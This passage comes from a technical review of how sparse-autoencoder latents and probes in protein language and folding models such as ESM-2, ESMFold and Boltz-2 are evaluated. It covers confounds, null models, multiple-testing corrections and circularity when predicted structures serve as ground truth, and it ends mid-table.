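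The gain of 0.318 therefore mostly measures how much easier the trunk makes it to read contacts with a simple classifier, and doesn't show that the language model lacked the information. A fairer baseline would add ESM-2's attention maps to the first regression. If the trunk latents still raised the AUROC substantially, the trunk would have computed contacts that are not already explicit in the language model's attention.

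### Strand orientation at a fixed distance

A classifier can often predict a relation between residues from the distance between them. Residues in paired strands are near each other, so a latent that tracks only distance would look like a detector of strand pairing. Liu and colleagues avoid this by taking strands that are already paired and asking whether they run parallel or antiparallel. They also compare pairs within a *common distance shell*, so both classes come from the same range of distances. The average distances of the classes differ by only 0.05 Å, and distance alone has an AUROC of 0.511, close to chance.

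Distance may be informative even if the averages are equal. In ideal antiparallel sheets, facing Cα atoms alternate between about 4.5 and 5.5 Å apart, while in parallel sheets they are all about 4.8 Å apart. AUROC measures only whether one class tends to have larger values, so it could be near 0.5 even if a distance close to 4.8 Å were a good sign of parallel strands. Giving the baseline classifier the distance in narrow bins would test for this.

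The shell also doesn't fix sequence separation. The two strands of a hairpin are always antiparallel and may pair residues only a few positions apart, whereas parallel strands need a longer connection to bring the chain back to the same end. Liu and colleagues give no baseline for sequence separation on this task. The type of fold could also help predict strand direction, since some proteins contain only antiparallel sheets. Either cue might explain part of ESM-2's already high score of 0.873. Sampling both classes from the same proteins and the same range of separations would make the test stricter.

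### Do the pair latents' labels hold up?

A language model wrote descriptions for 2,972 pair latents. Of those that Liu and colleagues could classify as either geometric or sequence-based, 91% were geometric, compared with 57% for the trunk's single-residue latents. To check the descriptions, they grouped the pair latents by label and trained a separate probe on each group. These are the AUROCs at the middle of the trunk:

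| Latents in the probe | Strand pairing | Helix contact, i to i + 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as strand or sheet | 0.938 | 0.839 |
| Labelled as helix | 0.737 | 0.989 |
| Labelled as general contact | 0.829 | 0.943 |
| Random group of the same size | 0.675 | 0.665 |
| All pair latents | 0.965 | 0.992 |

Each specialised group does best on its own relation. Choosing latents by label rather than by score also avoids inflating the results by picking the best of thousands. But the labels are not independent of the test, because the language model's prompt included each latent's typical distance, sequence separation and secondary structure. A latent active mostly between strands was therefore likely to get a strand label. The probes show that these descriptions hold on other proteins, which is a weaker result than discovering the relation from the label alone.

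Liu and colleagues also tested whether the pair latents affect one another. They switched off a latent in one block and measured the change in a later latent that it appeared to drive. The later latent changed 1.64 times as much as it did after a control change of the same size and alignment, and its change was larger than under the control in 88% of cases. ESMFold's predicted distances for the affected pairs shifted 1.81 times as much as under the control, so the latents have some influence on the predicted geometry.

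### One dictionary for residues and pairs

A protein of 500 residues has 250,000 ordered pairs, so pair latents take a lot of storage and are hard to inspect. Migliorini and colleagues' PairSAE instead gives each residue or ligand atom one set of latents and uses it to reconstruct both the single and the pair vectors. They applied it to Boltz-2, a co-folding model that also predicts how tightly a ligand binds.

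The method first summarises the pair vectors with a *singular value decomposition*, which finds the main patterns in a large table of numbers. It keeps 64 numbers for each residue's role as the first member of a pair and 64 for its role as the second. The autoencoder combines these 128 numbers with the 384 in the residue's own vector and expands them into 16,384 latents, hᵢ. It then reconstructs the vector of each pair as

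ẑ(i, j) = R hᵢ + C hⱼ + b,

where R and C are learned matrices and b is a learned offset.

This formula adds a contribution from each residue but has no term for the combination of the two, so it has the same limitation as the patches above. Suppose residues 30 and 95 touch, and so do 40 and 110, but 30 doesn't touch 110 and 40 doesn't touch 95. The reconstructed vectors of the two contacts have the same sum as those of the two non-contacts, so no linear readout of the reconstruction can rank both contacts above both non-contacts. The reconstruction can contain only the kind of row and column background that evaluators try to remove from attention maps with APC.

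The latents might still contain more information than the reconstruction, because the summary draws on the whole table of pairs. But a singular value decomposition leaves the sign of each pattern arbitrary, so the same role could appear as +0.2 in one protein and −0.2 in another. Migliorini and colleagues don't describe a step that makes the signs consistent. Inconsistent signs could make it harder for a latent to keep one meaning across proteins.

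They scored the latents against UniProt annotations rather than contacts. At the better of two layers, 29.1% of concepts had a latent with an F1 of at least 0.5, with recall counted per residue. The figure for individual units of the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 was 0.8%. One latent marked disulfide-bonded cysteines with an F1 of 0.79, but this label also doesn't specify which cysteines are bonded to each other.

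The comparison doesn't show that the pair vectors helped, because the baseline was a different model without an autoencoder. Training the same autoencoder on Boltz-2's single vectors alone would isolate the pair vectors' contribution. An evaluator could then fit a full bilinear readout to each autoencoder's latents and compare long-range contact precision (P@L/2) on the same held-out proteins.

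## Ruling out simpler explanations for a high score

PairSAE's latent for disulfide-bonded cysteines has an F1 of 0.79, but a latent that is active on every cysteine could also score well. If half the cysteines in a test set are bonded, it would have a precision of 0.50, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. Structural labels correlate with amino-acid type, position in the chain and protein family, and any of these can produce a high score. An evaluator can test each explanation with a baseline that predicts the label from that property alone.

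### Amino-acid identity

Valine and isoleucine are common in beta strands. Suppose a test set has 10,000 residues, 2,000 of them in strands. Of the 1,200 residues that are valine or isoleucine, 480 are in strands. Latent A is active on all 1,200. Latent B is active on only 450 of them, including 360 in strands.

| | Latent A | Latent B |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Recall | 0.24 | 0.18 |
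| F1 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| AUROC, all residues | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| AUROC, valines and isoleucines only | 0.50 | 0.81 |

The two latents have almost the same F1 and AUROC over all residues, but latent A contains only information already in the sequence. Counting recall per segment would raise its F1. If strands are five residues long and valine and isoleucine are scattered randomly among them, latent A is active in 75% of strands and its F1 rises to 0.52, above the usual cutoff for a match.

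Liu and colleagues control for identity by computing AUROC separately for each amino-acid type in each protein and averaging the results. They also report the AUROC that amino-acid type reaches by itself:

| Label | Identity alone | Best latent by ordinary AUROC | Same latent, within type | Latent chosen by within-type AUROC, within type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glycosylation | 0.972 | 0.950 | 0.563 | 0.782 |
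| Active site | 0.896 | 0.863 | 0.846 | 0.974 |
| Metal binding | 0.894 | 0.792 | 0.759 | 0.924 |
| Ligand binding | 0.673 | 0.771 | 0.747 | 0.761 |
| Signal peptide | 0.699 | 0.881 | 0.965 | 0.965 |

Glycosylation, the attachment of sugars, is the clearest case. The sugars in this benchmark attach to asparagine, and the latent with the best ordinary AUROC does little more than detect asparagine. Choosing by within-type score finds a latent with more information about the site, but its ordinary AUROC is only 0.691, so it would be poor at finding glycosylation sites by itself.

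Averaging over amino-acid types can give a low score to a latent that does well on only a few of them. Latent B has an AUROC of about 0.81 among valines and isoleucines and 0.50 among the other 18 types, where it is never active, so its average is only 0.53. For latents active on just a few types, reporting those types separately is better.

Another option is to fit a classifier to amino-acid type alone, add the latent, and report the gain. The baseline classifier can also include the neighbouring residues. For example, cells attach N-linked sugars to an asparagine only if a serine or threonine follows two positions later. A latent that detects this sequence pattern would score well on sugar attachment sites, even among asparagines, without containing any information about the fold. Setlur and colleagues test for such patterns by running MEME, a program that finds recurring motifs in a set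 of sequences, on 15-residue windows around each latent's strongest activations. The motifs predicted activations significantly better than chance for 69% to 78% of latents, depending on the layer.

Residue identity is sometimes a legitimate part of the answer. For example, only cysteines can form disulfide bonds. In such cases, the control measures how much information the latent adds beyond residue identity.

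### Position in the chain

Signal peptides, which direct a protein to the cell's export machinery, lie at the start of the chain. If 100 proteins each begin with a signal peptide of 22 residues, a rule that labels the first 20 residues of every protein as signal peptide has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.91 and an F1 of 0.95. A latent with an F1 of 0.90 on these proteins does worse than the rule. Adding 400 proteins without signal peptides to the test set lowers the rule's precision to 0.20 and its F1 to 0.33. If the latent still scores 0.90, position can't explain the score.

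Setlur and colleagues compare each latent with 22 position rules, including the first 5 residues, the last tenth of the chain and the middle third. At least one rule was significant for 62% of latents in layer 2, 79% in layer 4 and 71% in layer 6. Most latents are also significant for geometry, so these figures don't show that position explains most of them. The coverage figures for layer 4 imply that at least 78% of its latents passed both tests.

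When several explanations are significant for the same latent, the evaluator has to compare how well each predicts the latent's activations. The published scores can't be compared directly because Setlur and colleagues use F1 for position and PR-AUC for geometry. It would be fairer to fit one classifier to position and amino-acid type, fit another with geometry added, and report the gain in PR-AUC.

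### Protein family

A latent can also score well by recognising the kind of protein. For example, a dataset might contain 1,000 proteins of 300 residues, of which 50 are kinases with an ATP pocket of 20 residues each. If a latent is active on every residue of every kinase and nowhere else, its AUROC for the kinase pockets is 0.98, because nearly all the negatives are in other proteins. If the negatives come only from the kinases, its AUROC is 0.50. Its precision is 0.07 with either set of negatives, so in this example the low precision is already enough to reveal the problem.

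*Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models* (Hinjos and Urcelay, 2026) takes its negatives from the same proteins as its positives for this reason. However, such a test can't show whether a latent is also active in unrelated proteins. It also makes position a more plausible alternative explanation for a high score, as in the signal peptide example. Reporting one score with negatives from the same proteins and another with negatives from all proteins addresses both problems.

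Protein family can also affect a fitted classifier's score through the way the data are split. In one test by Liu and colleagues, latents seemed to predict how mutations change a protein's stability, but AUROC fell to 0.55 once no protein was in both the training and test sets.

### Burial and conservation

Catalytic residues and binding sites tend to lie towards the middle of a protein and to change little in evolution. Liu and colleagues measured how much of a latent's score these two tendencies could account for, using 139 proteins linked to brain disease and counting only those that ESMFold predicts confidently:

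| AUROC | Active site | Metal binding | Ligand binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESMFold trunk latents | 0.899 | 0.815 | 0.778 |
| Distance to the protein's centre | 0.825 | 0.802 | 0.775 |
| Evolutionary conservation | 0.927 | 0.883 | 0.826 |

For metal and ligand binding, the latents do barely better than distance to the centre, and conservation does better than the latents on all three labels. The latents may still contain information that conservation doesn't. An evaluator could test this by comparing only residues that are about equally conserved, much as Liu and colleagues held the distance between residues fixed when they tested strand orientation.

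### What each null model preserves

A *null model* gives the scores we would expect if the relation being tested were absent. It keeps some properties of the data and destroys others, so a score higher than the null model's rules out only explanations based on the properties it keeps.

| Null model | What it keeps | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Activations shuffled freely within each protein | Number of active residues per protein | Runs of active residues; links to amino-acid type, position and structure |
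| Activations shuffled among residues of one type in a protein | Activity on each amino-acid type | Runs; links to position and structure |
| Activations shifted along the chain, with the end wrapping round to the start | Number of active residues and nearly all runs | Links to amino-acid type, position and structure |
| Activations shuffled between proteins at the same position | Preference for certain positions | Links to the individual protein |
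| Language model with random or shuffled weights | Input sequence and architecture | Everything the model learned |
| Untrained dictionary | The trained model's vectors | Directions learned by the autoencoder |

Latent A, which is active on every valine and isoleucine, scores much higher on strands than it does when its activations are shuffled freely across residues. Shuffling them only among residues of the same amino-acid type leaves every activation as it was, so the score stays the same.

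Free shuffling is also too weak a test for labels that come in runs, such as helices. Suppose a protein of 200 residues has five separate helices of 16 residues each, and a latent is active on one run of ten residues, all inside a helix. Free shuffling scatters the ten active residues, so they all land in helices only about once in 14,000 shuffles. A *circular shift* keeps the run together. The run fits inside a 16-residue helix in seven positions, so 35 of the 200 possible shifts, or 17.5%, put it entirely within a helix. Under circular shifts, the same result would have to occur in six such proteins to be as unlikely as free shuffling makes it seem in one.

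A protein of 200 residues has only 200 different shifts, so the test needs many proteins, each with its own random shift. Shifting the activations rather than the labels is best because it keeps the mask for missing residues in place. In proteins built from regular repeats, some shifts line up with the original pattern again, which makes the test stricter than intended.

### Untrained models and untrained dictionaries

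To test whether a match depends on what the language model learned, an evaluator needs an untrained version of the model. Shuffling activations or labels can't show this. Simon and Zou used a model with shuffled weights as a control, and its latents matched amino-acid types but no biological concepts.

In *RumiFold*, Lu, Bau and Jin (2026) taught Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose chat model, to predict protein structures by training small added matrices called *adapters* and leaving the original weights unchanged. Switching off the adapters gives a convenient version of this control. In the version trained only on structures, 39 attention heads had an AUROC above 0.85 for contacts. With the adapters off, the best of the 1,152 heads reached 0.67, which is a fairer baseline for the best head than 0.5. Some heads may score above 0.5 because they favour residues close together in the sequence, which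 are in contact more often, and picking the best of so many heads raises the score further.

Lu and colleagues also tested the dictionary itself by comparing it with an untrained one of the same size. They trained autoencoders with 16,384 latents, 64 active at a time, on values that RumiFold stores for each residue, and compared the latents with annotations from 100,000 Swiss-Prot proteins. The annotations covered 562 labels for residues and 8,714 for whole proteins. A latent received a label only if it predicted the annotation on held-out proteins better than the untrained dictionary did. In the trained dictionary, 13.7% of the latents got a label, compared with 1.1% in the untrained one. Chance matches could therefore account for roughly one in twelve of the trained dictionary's labels.

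This is good evidence that training the autoencoder matters, but it doesn't show what RumiFold gained from learning to fold, because both dictionaries use activations from the same trained model. A dictionary trained on RumiFold's input, which comes from ESMC, had an even higher share of labelled latents (21.3%), but most of those detect protein families. It had dedicated latents for only 7 of 69 active-site labels, compared with 19 for RumiFold's dictionary. The share of labelled latents is therefore a poor measure of how much information a dictionary contains about particular residues.

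An untrained dictionary is a fair control only if its latents are active about as often as the trained ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026), a study of a language model for text, shows that matching the average number of active latents isn't enough. Its trained and random dictionaries averaged 127.8 and 122.6 active latents per token, but the random dictionary's median was only 50, and 11% of its latents were never active in the calibration sample. Latents that are never active can't match anything, so including them makes the trained dictionary look better. Fixing the number of active latents per residue removes part of the problem, and comparing latents that are active about equally often removes most of the rest.

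The control matters even more for probes that combine several latents. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested text-model autoencoders whose encoder or decoder kept its random starting values. With probes that used five latents, these autoencoders scored within 3% to 8% of fully trained ones. A good score from such a probe is therefore weak evidence that the individual latents mean anything. The much larger gap in RumiFold is consistent with this, because it was measured with single latents and a completely untrained dictionary.

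### Control tasks

A probe can also score well by memorising. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to call "walk" a verb without using any information about grammar. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for this:

1. Give every word in the vocabulary a random label.
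2. Relabel the whole dataset, so that a word has the same random label wherever it occurs.
3. Train the same kind of probe on the random labels.
4. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real task. The difference is the probe's *selectivity*.

This recipe doesn't carry over directly to proteins, because there are only 20 amino-acid types. Liu and colleagues could identify the amino acid perfectly from ESMFold's latents, so almost any probe would learn 20 random labels. Giving a random label to each of the 8,000 possible three-residue fragments makes a harder control. Suppose 40% of residues are helix and 40% of fragments get a positive label. A linear probe might reach 85% accuracy on helices and 62% on the control, where always answering "negative" gets 60%. A neural network might reach 88% on helices and 80% on the control. The network is more accurate, but its selectivity is 8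 points, compared with 23 for the linear probe, so its helix score is weaker evidence about the language model. Hewitt and Liang similarly found that linear and bilinear probes labelled parts of speech in text about as accurately as small neural networks, but more selectively.

Low selectivity may also come from information already in the model's vectors. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that scored 74% on random labels, although other experiments in the study suggested that the probe itself learned very little. The paper's explanation is that the test wrongly assumes the vectors contain no information about the random labels. The vectors contain each word's identity, which determines its random label. The random-weights check suggested earlier for contact readouts is useful here too.

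Control tasks can also test other explanations, such as position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two such controls in text models. One gives every position a single random label, and the other shuffles the real labels among examples at the same position. The real probes beat the second control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.26 to 0.28 AUROC depending on the model, so position alone did not explain their scores. For proteins, the second control would shuffle helix labels among residues at, say, position 10 of many chains.

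### Thousands of latents and hundreds of labels

A single latent has no weights to fit, so it can't memorise a label, but testing enough pairs of latents and labels will produce some matches by chance. Simon and Zou's 10,240 latents and 433 labels make 4.4 million pairs in each layer. Even if no latent were related to any label, about 220,000 of those pairs would have a p-value below 0.05.

The Bonferroni correction would lower the cutoff to about 0.00000001. A permutation test can't return a p-value that small without almost 90 million shuffles for every pair. The evaluator can avoid this by making the search for a label part of the test:

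1. Find the latent's best score over all labels and thresholds.
2. Apply a random circular shift to its activations in each protein, and search all labels and thresholds again.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times, and count how often the best shifted score is at least as high as the real one.
4. Apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the resulting p-values, one per latent.

Searching again in step 2 is essential because an unrelated latent with a 1% chance of passing on each of 433 independent labels has a 99% chance of passing on at least one. Real labels overlap, which lowers that figure, but the new search accounts for this automatically.

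Setlur and colleagues correct for the number of latents separately for each of five kinds of annotation, then count a latent as annotated if it passes on any of them. The 5% limit on false positives therefore holds within each kind but not for the combined total. This makes little difference in layer 4, where 92.8% of latents pass on geometry alone and 93.5% pass on at least one of the five.

### Low scores have simple explanations too

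As with strands in Boltz-1, a low score for the best latent may mean only that the information is spread across several latents. Hinjos and Urcelay tested this with a *diffusion model*, which learns to turn random noise into realistic ESM-2 vectors. They compared its internal units with Simon and Zou's latents on 110 Swiss-Prot labels. For each label, they chose the best unit and the best latent on half of the proteins and scored them on the other half.

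| | ESM-2, 8 million | ESM-2, 650 million |
|---|---|---|
| Mean AUROC, best diffusion unit | 0.903 | 0.932 |
| Mean AUROC, best latent | 0.845 | 0.872 |
| Labels on which the diffusion unit wins | 104 | 105 |
| Of these, labels on which up to 20 latents match it | 94 | 101 |

A single diffusion unit usually beat a single latent, but a probe on at most 20 latents matched it for the great majority of labels. The remaining gaps were mostly tiny, with a median of about 0.004. The full dictionary also predicted about three-quarters of the variation in a typical winning unit. Hinjos and Urcelay conclude that the diffusion units mostly concentrate information that the dictionary already contains.

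The diffusion model also had more candidates to match against each label. Its 24 blocks of 1,280 units, read at three noise levels, give about 92,000 candidates, compared with 10,240 latents for the smaller ESM-2. Scoring on held-out proteins removes the inflation from selecting units that matched by chance, but a larger pool is still more likely to contain a unit that fits a label well.

The best latent for strands had an AUROC of 0.621 in the smaller ESM-2 and 0.555 in the larger one. For helices, the figures were 0.615 and 0.553. The lower scores don't necessarily mean that the larger model contains less information about secondary structure, because for strands, a probe on 20 latents matched the best diffusion unit in both models, at 0.748 and 0.714. Swiss-Prot's incomplete helix and strand annotations probably lower all of these scores.

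Before concluding that a dictionary lacks a label, an evaluator should plot the score against the number of latents in the probe. The evaluator should also plot this curve for an untrained dictionary, because probes on several latents can score well even when the dictionary is partly random.

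## Using predicted structures as ground truth

Controls such as shuffled activations and untrained dictionaries cannot detect errors in the labels. If the labels come from a predicted structure, some will be wrong, and the predictor may make the same mistakes as the model under test.

Suppose a predicted structure labels 1,000 residues as helix or not helix, and 50 of the labels are wrong. A latent that matches the true structure everywhere scores 95% against these labels, while one that makes the same 50 mistakes as the predictor scores 100%. The less accurate latent ranks first, and an amino-acid baseline wouldn't reveal the problem, because it uses the same labels. This kind of agreement, which arises because the labels and the model under test share a source, is called *circularity*.

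### How far shared errors can inflate a score

Let e be the share of labels that are wrong, m the share of residues on which the latent is wrong, and b the share on which both are wrong. With only two possible labels, two wrong answers always agree, so

agreement = 1 − e − m + 2b.

For a latent that is wrong on 8% of residues, the true accuracy is 92%. If 5% of the labels are wrong, its measured accuracy depends on how many errors it shares with them:

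| Shared errors | b | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 87% |
| As many as chance would produce | 0.4% | 87.8% |
| All of the label errors | 5% | 97% |

Circularity can raise a latent's measured accuracy above its true accuracy by at most the label error rate, here five points, because the latent can't share more errors with the labels than the labels contain. A latent that shares no errors with the labels scores five points below its true accuracy, so two latents could be ranked in the wrong order even if their true accuracies differ by almost ten points.

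The predictor's errors can distort scores more when the label is rare. Suppose 200 of 10,000 residue pairs are contacts, and the predictor also labels 200 pairs as contacts but gets only 150 of them right. It has 50 false positives and misses 50 contacts, so 1% of all labels are wrong. Against these labels, an attention head that finds exactly the true contacts has a precision of 0.75, while one that copies the predictor has a precision of 1. For contacts and binding sites, the evaluator therefore needs the error rate among the positives, which can be far higher than the overall rate.

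### From shared evolution to shared parts

Labels and latents can share a source in several ways, listed here from the weakest connection to the strongest:

| Connection | Latents or heads from | Labels from |
|---|---|---|
| Both models learned from the same evolutionary record | ESM-2 | AlphaFold DB |
| The tested model trained on predicted structures | ProstT5 | AlphaFold DB |
| The predictor is built on the tested model | ESM-2 | ESMFold |
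| The tested model supplies its own labels | ESMFold | ESMFold |

AlphaFold takes an alignment of related sequences as input, and ESM-2 was trained on a large collection of sequences that includes many of the same families. The same coevolution can therefore lead both models to the same error. For example, *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023) describes PDB entry 7e1d, a domain-swapped dimer in which each chain packs part of itself against the other. AlphaFold instead predicted a compact single chain. An attention head that linked the coevolving positions would probably match contacts in the predicted chain but not in one chain of the crystal structure.

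This connection is the weakest because AlphaFold also learned from experimental structures, which ESM-2's training data did not include. But AlphaFold depends heavily on evolutionary information. *AlphaFold two years on* (Kovalevskiy, Mateos-Garcia and Tunyasuvunakool, 2024) describes an experiment in which AlphaFold ranked candidate structures well without an alignment. The researchers who ran the experiment concluded that AlphaFold still needs coevolution data or a template to find good candidates. Proteins with few relatives are therefore likely to be difficult for both AlphaFold and ESM-2.

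**Training on predicted structures.** *Task- and dataset-specific information in protein language models* (2026) lists the training data of several current models. ProstT5 is ProtT5 further trained to translate between amino-acid sequences and *3Di* structure tokens for 17 million AlphaFold DB structures. These tokens come from the structure-search program Foldseek, and each one describes the local surroundings of one residue. SaProt was also trained on AlphaFold DB structures in this form, as was the model in *Accurate, Interdisciplinary and Transparent Structure-property Understanding with Deep Native Structural Reasoning* (2026). Biohub describes ESMC's training data as about 2.8 billion sequences, so ESMC is not in this group.

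If AlphaFold tended to make helices one residue too long, ProstT5 could learn to do the same, and AlphaFold DB labels would count the extra residue as correct. Removing the test proteins from the training data wouldn't solve this. The 2026 model's text-linked training data excludes proteins with more than 30% sequence identity to its benchmarks' test proteins. This keeps particular answers out of that part of the training data but doesn't remove an error that AlphaFold makes across many proteins. The problem is worse if the evaluator also gives the model structure tokens as input, because a latent can then copy the local shape directly from them.

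**A predictor built on the tested model.** ESMFold doesn't use an alignment, so it depends on ESM-2's vectors for most of its evolutionary information. If those vectors represent a loop as a helix, ESMFold will probably predict a helix there, and an ESM-2 helix latent that is active on the loop will count as correct. ESMFold2 depends in the same way on the 6-billion-parameter ESMC, whose sparse autoencoders Biohub released alongside it. Its structures are a tempting source of labels because the ESM Atlas contains more than a billion of them, which Scientific American reports is over 800 million more than AlphaFold DB has. ESMFold2 can also take an alignment as input, which would make its labels somewhat less dependent on ESMC.

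Experiments that edit latents often have this problem too. Hinjos and Urcelay held a latent of the 8-million-parameter ESM-2 at a fixed value while the model rewrote short random sequences. They predicted the structures of the resulting sequences with ESMFold and used DSSP to identify helices and strands. Only the helix edits gave consistent improvements. ESMFold is built on the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2, a different model with similar training data. It may therefore predict a helix for a sequence with the patterns that ESM-2 associates with helices, even if the real protein wouldn't form one. AlphaFold wouldn't help much, because sequences generated from random starting points may have no natural relatives to align. Making a few of the proteins and measuring their helix content in the laboratory would be a more independent test.

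### Checking a folding model on its own fold

Circularity is strongest when a model's latents are checked against the same model's predicted structures, as Liu and colleagues did with ESMFold. They applied latents from the last block of the folding trunk to 300 human proteins with no functional-site annotations in UniProt, using thresholds they had set on annotated proteins. The disulfide latent flagged 1,121 cysteines in 201 proteins as bonded. In ESMFold's predicted structures, 594 of these cysteines (53%) had a partner within 6.5 Å, measured between Cβ atoms.

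The latent is computed from the last block's vectors, which are also the input to the module that places the atoms, so this test is less independent of the latent than Liu and colleagues suggest. If the trunk wrongly represents two cysteines as bonded, the latent will be active on both, and the module will tend to put them close together. The 594 successes therefore show that the latent is consistent with ESMFold's output, but not that the bonds exist.

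The 527 failures are more informative, since those cysteines have no nearby partner even in ESMFold's own structure. Some may be false positives, and others may bond to a different chain or lie in badly predicted regions. The 53% rate also needs a baseline, because it would mean very little if 50% of the cysteines that the latent did not flag also had a partner within 6.5 Å. The Cβ atoms of bonded cysteines are usually only about 4 Å apart, so the 6.5 Å limit is generous, and cysteines gathered around a zinc ion could meet it without forming a bond.

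Repeating the measurement on AlphaFold DB models of the same proteins would reduce the circularity but not remove it, because ESMFold's training data included about 12 million structures predicted by AlphaFold. For proteins with a PDB entry, the experimental structure would be better still. Two of the study's other checks don't use ESMFold's structures, though both are easy to pass by chance. Of 154 predicted glycosylation sites, 82 had the required sequence pattern, and of 999 predicted signal-peptide residues, 634 were among the first 35 in the chain.

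Liu and colleagues also measured how well the latents predict the quality of the fold. On held-out proteins, a regression on the last block's latents explained 84% of the variation in pLDDT, ESMFold's own confidence score, but only 60% of the variation in true accuracy, which they calculated from reference structures. Using pLDDT in place of true accuracy would have made the latents look considerably more informative.

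### How accurate confident predictions are

The main defence of predicted labels is that most of them are right. If a prediction nearly matches the experimental structure, a latent gets nearly the same score from either, whatever the structure predictor has in common with the model being scored. Terwilliger and colleagues measured how closely AlphaFold predictions made without templates match crystal structures from December 2021 to May 2022. These structures were new to AlphaFold, which was trained only on PDB structures from before May 2018.

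| AlphaFold's pLDDT | Median Cα error (Å) | Error above 2 Å | Share of residues tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 | 10% | 86% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 | 22% | 10% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 | 33% | 2% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 | 77% | 2% |
| Two crystal structures of the same protein | 0.3 | 5% | – |

The last row gives a realistic limit. It compares crystal structures with the same contents but a different arrangement of molecules, so it includes the ordinary effects of flexibility and packing. Even at a pLDDT above 90, AlphaFold's typical error is twice the typical difference between those structures.

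A structure in the PDB is a researcher's interpretation of the data. To compare AlphaFold's predictions with the data more directly, Terwilliger and colleagues calculated 102 electron density maps, which show where a crystal's electrons are concentrated, without using the deposited structures. The mean correlation with the maps was 0.56 for the predictions and 0.86 for the deposited structures. They had used AlphaFold models to help produce the maps, so any bias should have favoured the predictions.

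AlphaFold's errors matter less for most labels than a correlation of 0.56 suggests, because much of the error is a gradual distortion across the whole protein. Smoothly bending the predictions to fit the deposited structures reduced the median deviation from 1.0 to 0.4 Å, which is also the median for pairs of crystal structures treated the same way. A helix that has shifted by 2 Å as a unit is still a helix and still touches most of the same neighbours.

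*Contacts* within a domain should be reliable. In regions with a pLDDT above 70, distances between atoms 4 to 8 Å apart differed from the deposited structure by a median of about 0.1 Å, no more than between two crystal structures. If the number of pairs grows with the cube of distance, about 4% of pairs within 8 Å lie within 0.1 Å of the cutoff. If 0.1 Å errors were equally likely to lengthen or shorten a distance, the contact map would lose about half of these pairs and gain a similar number from just outside the cutoff. For atoms about 50 Å apart, the median difference was 0.7 Å, compared with 0.4 Å between crystal structures. Contacts between domains are less certain, because a domain can have the right shape but the wrong position.

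*Secondary structure* depends on the backbone and its hydrogen bonds, which AlphaFold often predicts well. Kovalevskiy and colleagues describe a comparison with NMR data on 904 human proteins. AlphaFold's model had a significantly better quality score for 30% of them, and the deposited NMR structure did better for 2%. The original study suggests that AlphaFold can place hydrogen bonds more correctly. For some proteins, DSSP labels from AlphaFold may therefore be better than those from an NMR entry.

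*Solvent exposure and binding pockets* depend more on side chains. Terwilliger and colleagues found that 20% of side chains in residues with a pLDDT above 70 differed from the deposited structure by at least 1.5 Å, and 7% clearly contradicted the density map. Between pairs of crystal structures, the figures were 6% and 2%. Predictions were no better for functionally important residues. Of the 733 named in the original publications, 53 (7%) were incompatible with the maps. Pocket labels are also less reliable because the predicted structures lack ligands.

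Experiments that don't determine a structure broadly agree. *Cross-linking* joins amino acids that are close together in space, so it can test predicted distances inside a cell. In one dataset from human cells, confident AlphaFold models of proteins without an experimental structure satisfied 92% of the cross-links within a chain, compared with 89% to 99% for PDB structures. In another, from the hair-like cilia of a single-celled organism, the models satisfied 86.2%, and the violations were mostly in low-confidence regions or between domains.

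### What a pLDDT filter removes

The usual precaution is to discard residues with a pLDDT below 70, or below 90 for a stricter test. The share removed depends on the organism. According to Terwilliger and colleagues, 42% of residues in AlphaFold's human proteins score below 70, and only 36% score above 90. In *E. coli*, 73% score above 90. If a test set has equal numbers of human and *E. coli* residues, a cutoff of 90 leaves a set that is about two-thirds *E. coli*.

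Many of the residues discarded for low pLDDT have no fixed structure, so removing them from a test of helices or contacts is reasonable. Kovalevskiy and colleagues describe low pLDDT as one of the best available predictors of disorder. But the filter also removes structured regions that AlphaFold could not predict, often because the protein has few known relatives. The remaining sample is weighted towards ordered proteins from well-conserved families with many sequences. Language models probably do best on these families too, so the filter raises scores partly by keeping the easier proteins.

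Filtering out low-confidence residues also changes the base rate. Suppose 300 of 1,000 residues are helix, and 400 have low confidence, including 20 of the helix residues. After filtering, 280 of 600 residues are helix, so the base rate rises from 30% to 47%. A random latent's precision rises by the same amount, so the evaluator has to recalculate the baseline on the filtered residues.

The filter can hide much of what a latent does. Suppose a latent is active on 100 residues, 60 of which pass the filter, and 57 of those 60 are helix. Its filtered precision is 0.95, but that figure covers only 60% of the residues where it is active. If the other 40 are disordered, "helix" is an incomplete description of the latent. Reporting the share of activations that pass the filter shows how much of the latent's activity the precision leaves out.

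Filtering by the tested model's own confidence is riskier. Liu and colleagues found that, in ESMFold, latents for buried cores and buried strands tended to be active where the prediction was accurate, while latents for exposed, flexible or terminal residues were active where it was less accurate and less confident. A filter based on ESMFold's pLDDT would therefore keep a larger share of some latents' activations than of others'.

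AlphaFold makes some errors with high confidence, so they remain after any confidence filter. In PDB entry 7s5l, it gave residues 137 to 142 a pLDDT above 90, but its backbone fits the density map poorly there, while the deposited structure fits closely. For contacts between domains, an evaluator should also filter pairs by predicted aligned error. The evaluator can report the score and base rate for each pLDDT band instead of relying on one cutoff. If a latent scores well only above 90, it may work only on easier proteins, or bad labels may be lowering its score in the lower bands, and the evaluator needs experimental structures to tell which.

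### The check on seven crystal structures

Setlur and colleagues used AlphaFold structures to test whether backbone geometry predicts where ESM-2's latents are active. They acknowledge the potential circularity. In their defence, they cite the work of Rao and colleagues on contacts in ESM-1b, and they note that the median pLDDT of AlphaFold's Swiss-Prot structures is 91.35. They also repeated the analysis on seven proteins with crystal structures:

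| Protein | PDB entry | Difference between structures (r.m.s.d., Å) | Active residues | PR-AUC, AlphaFold | PR-AUC, crystal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P75804 | 2g8s | 0.13 | 182 | 0.974 | 0.965 |
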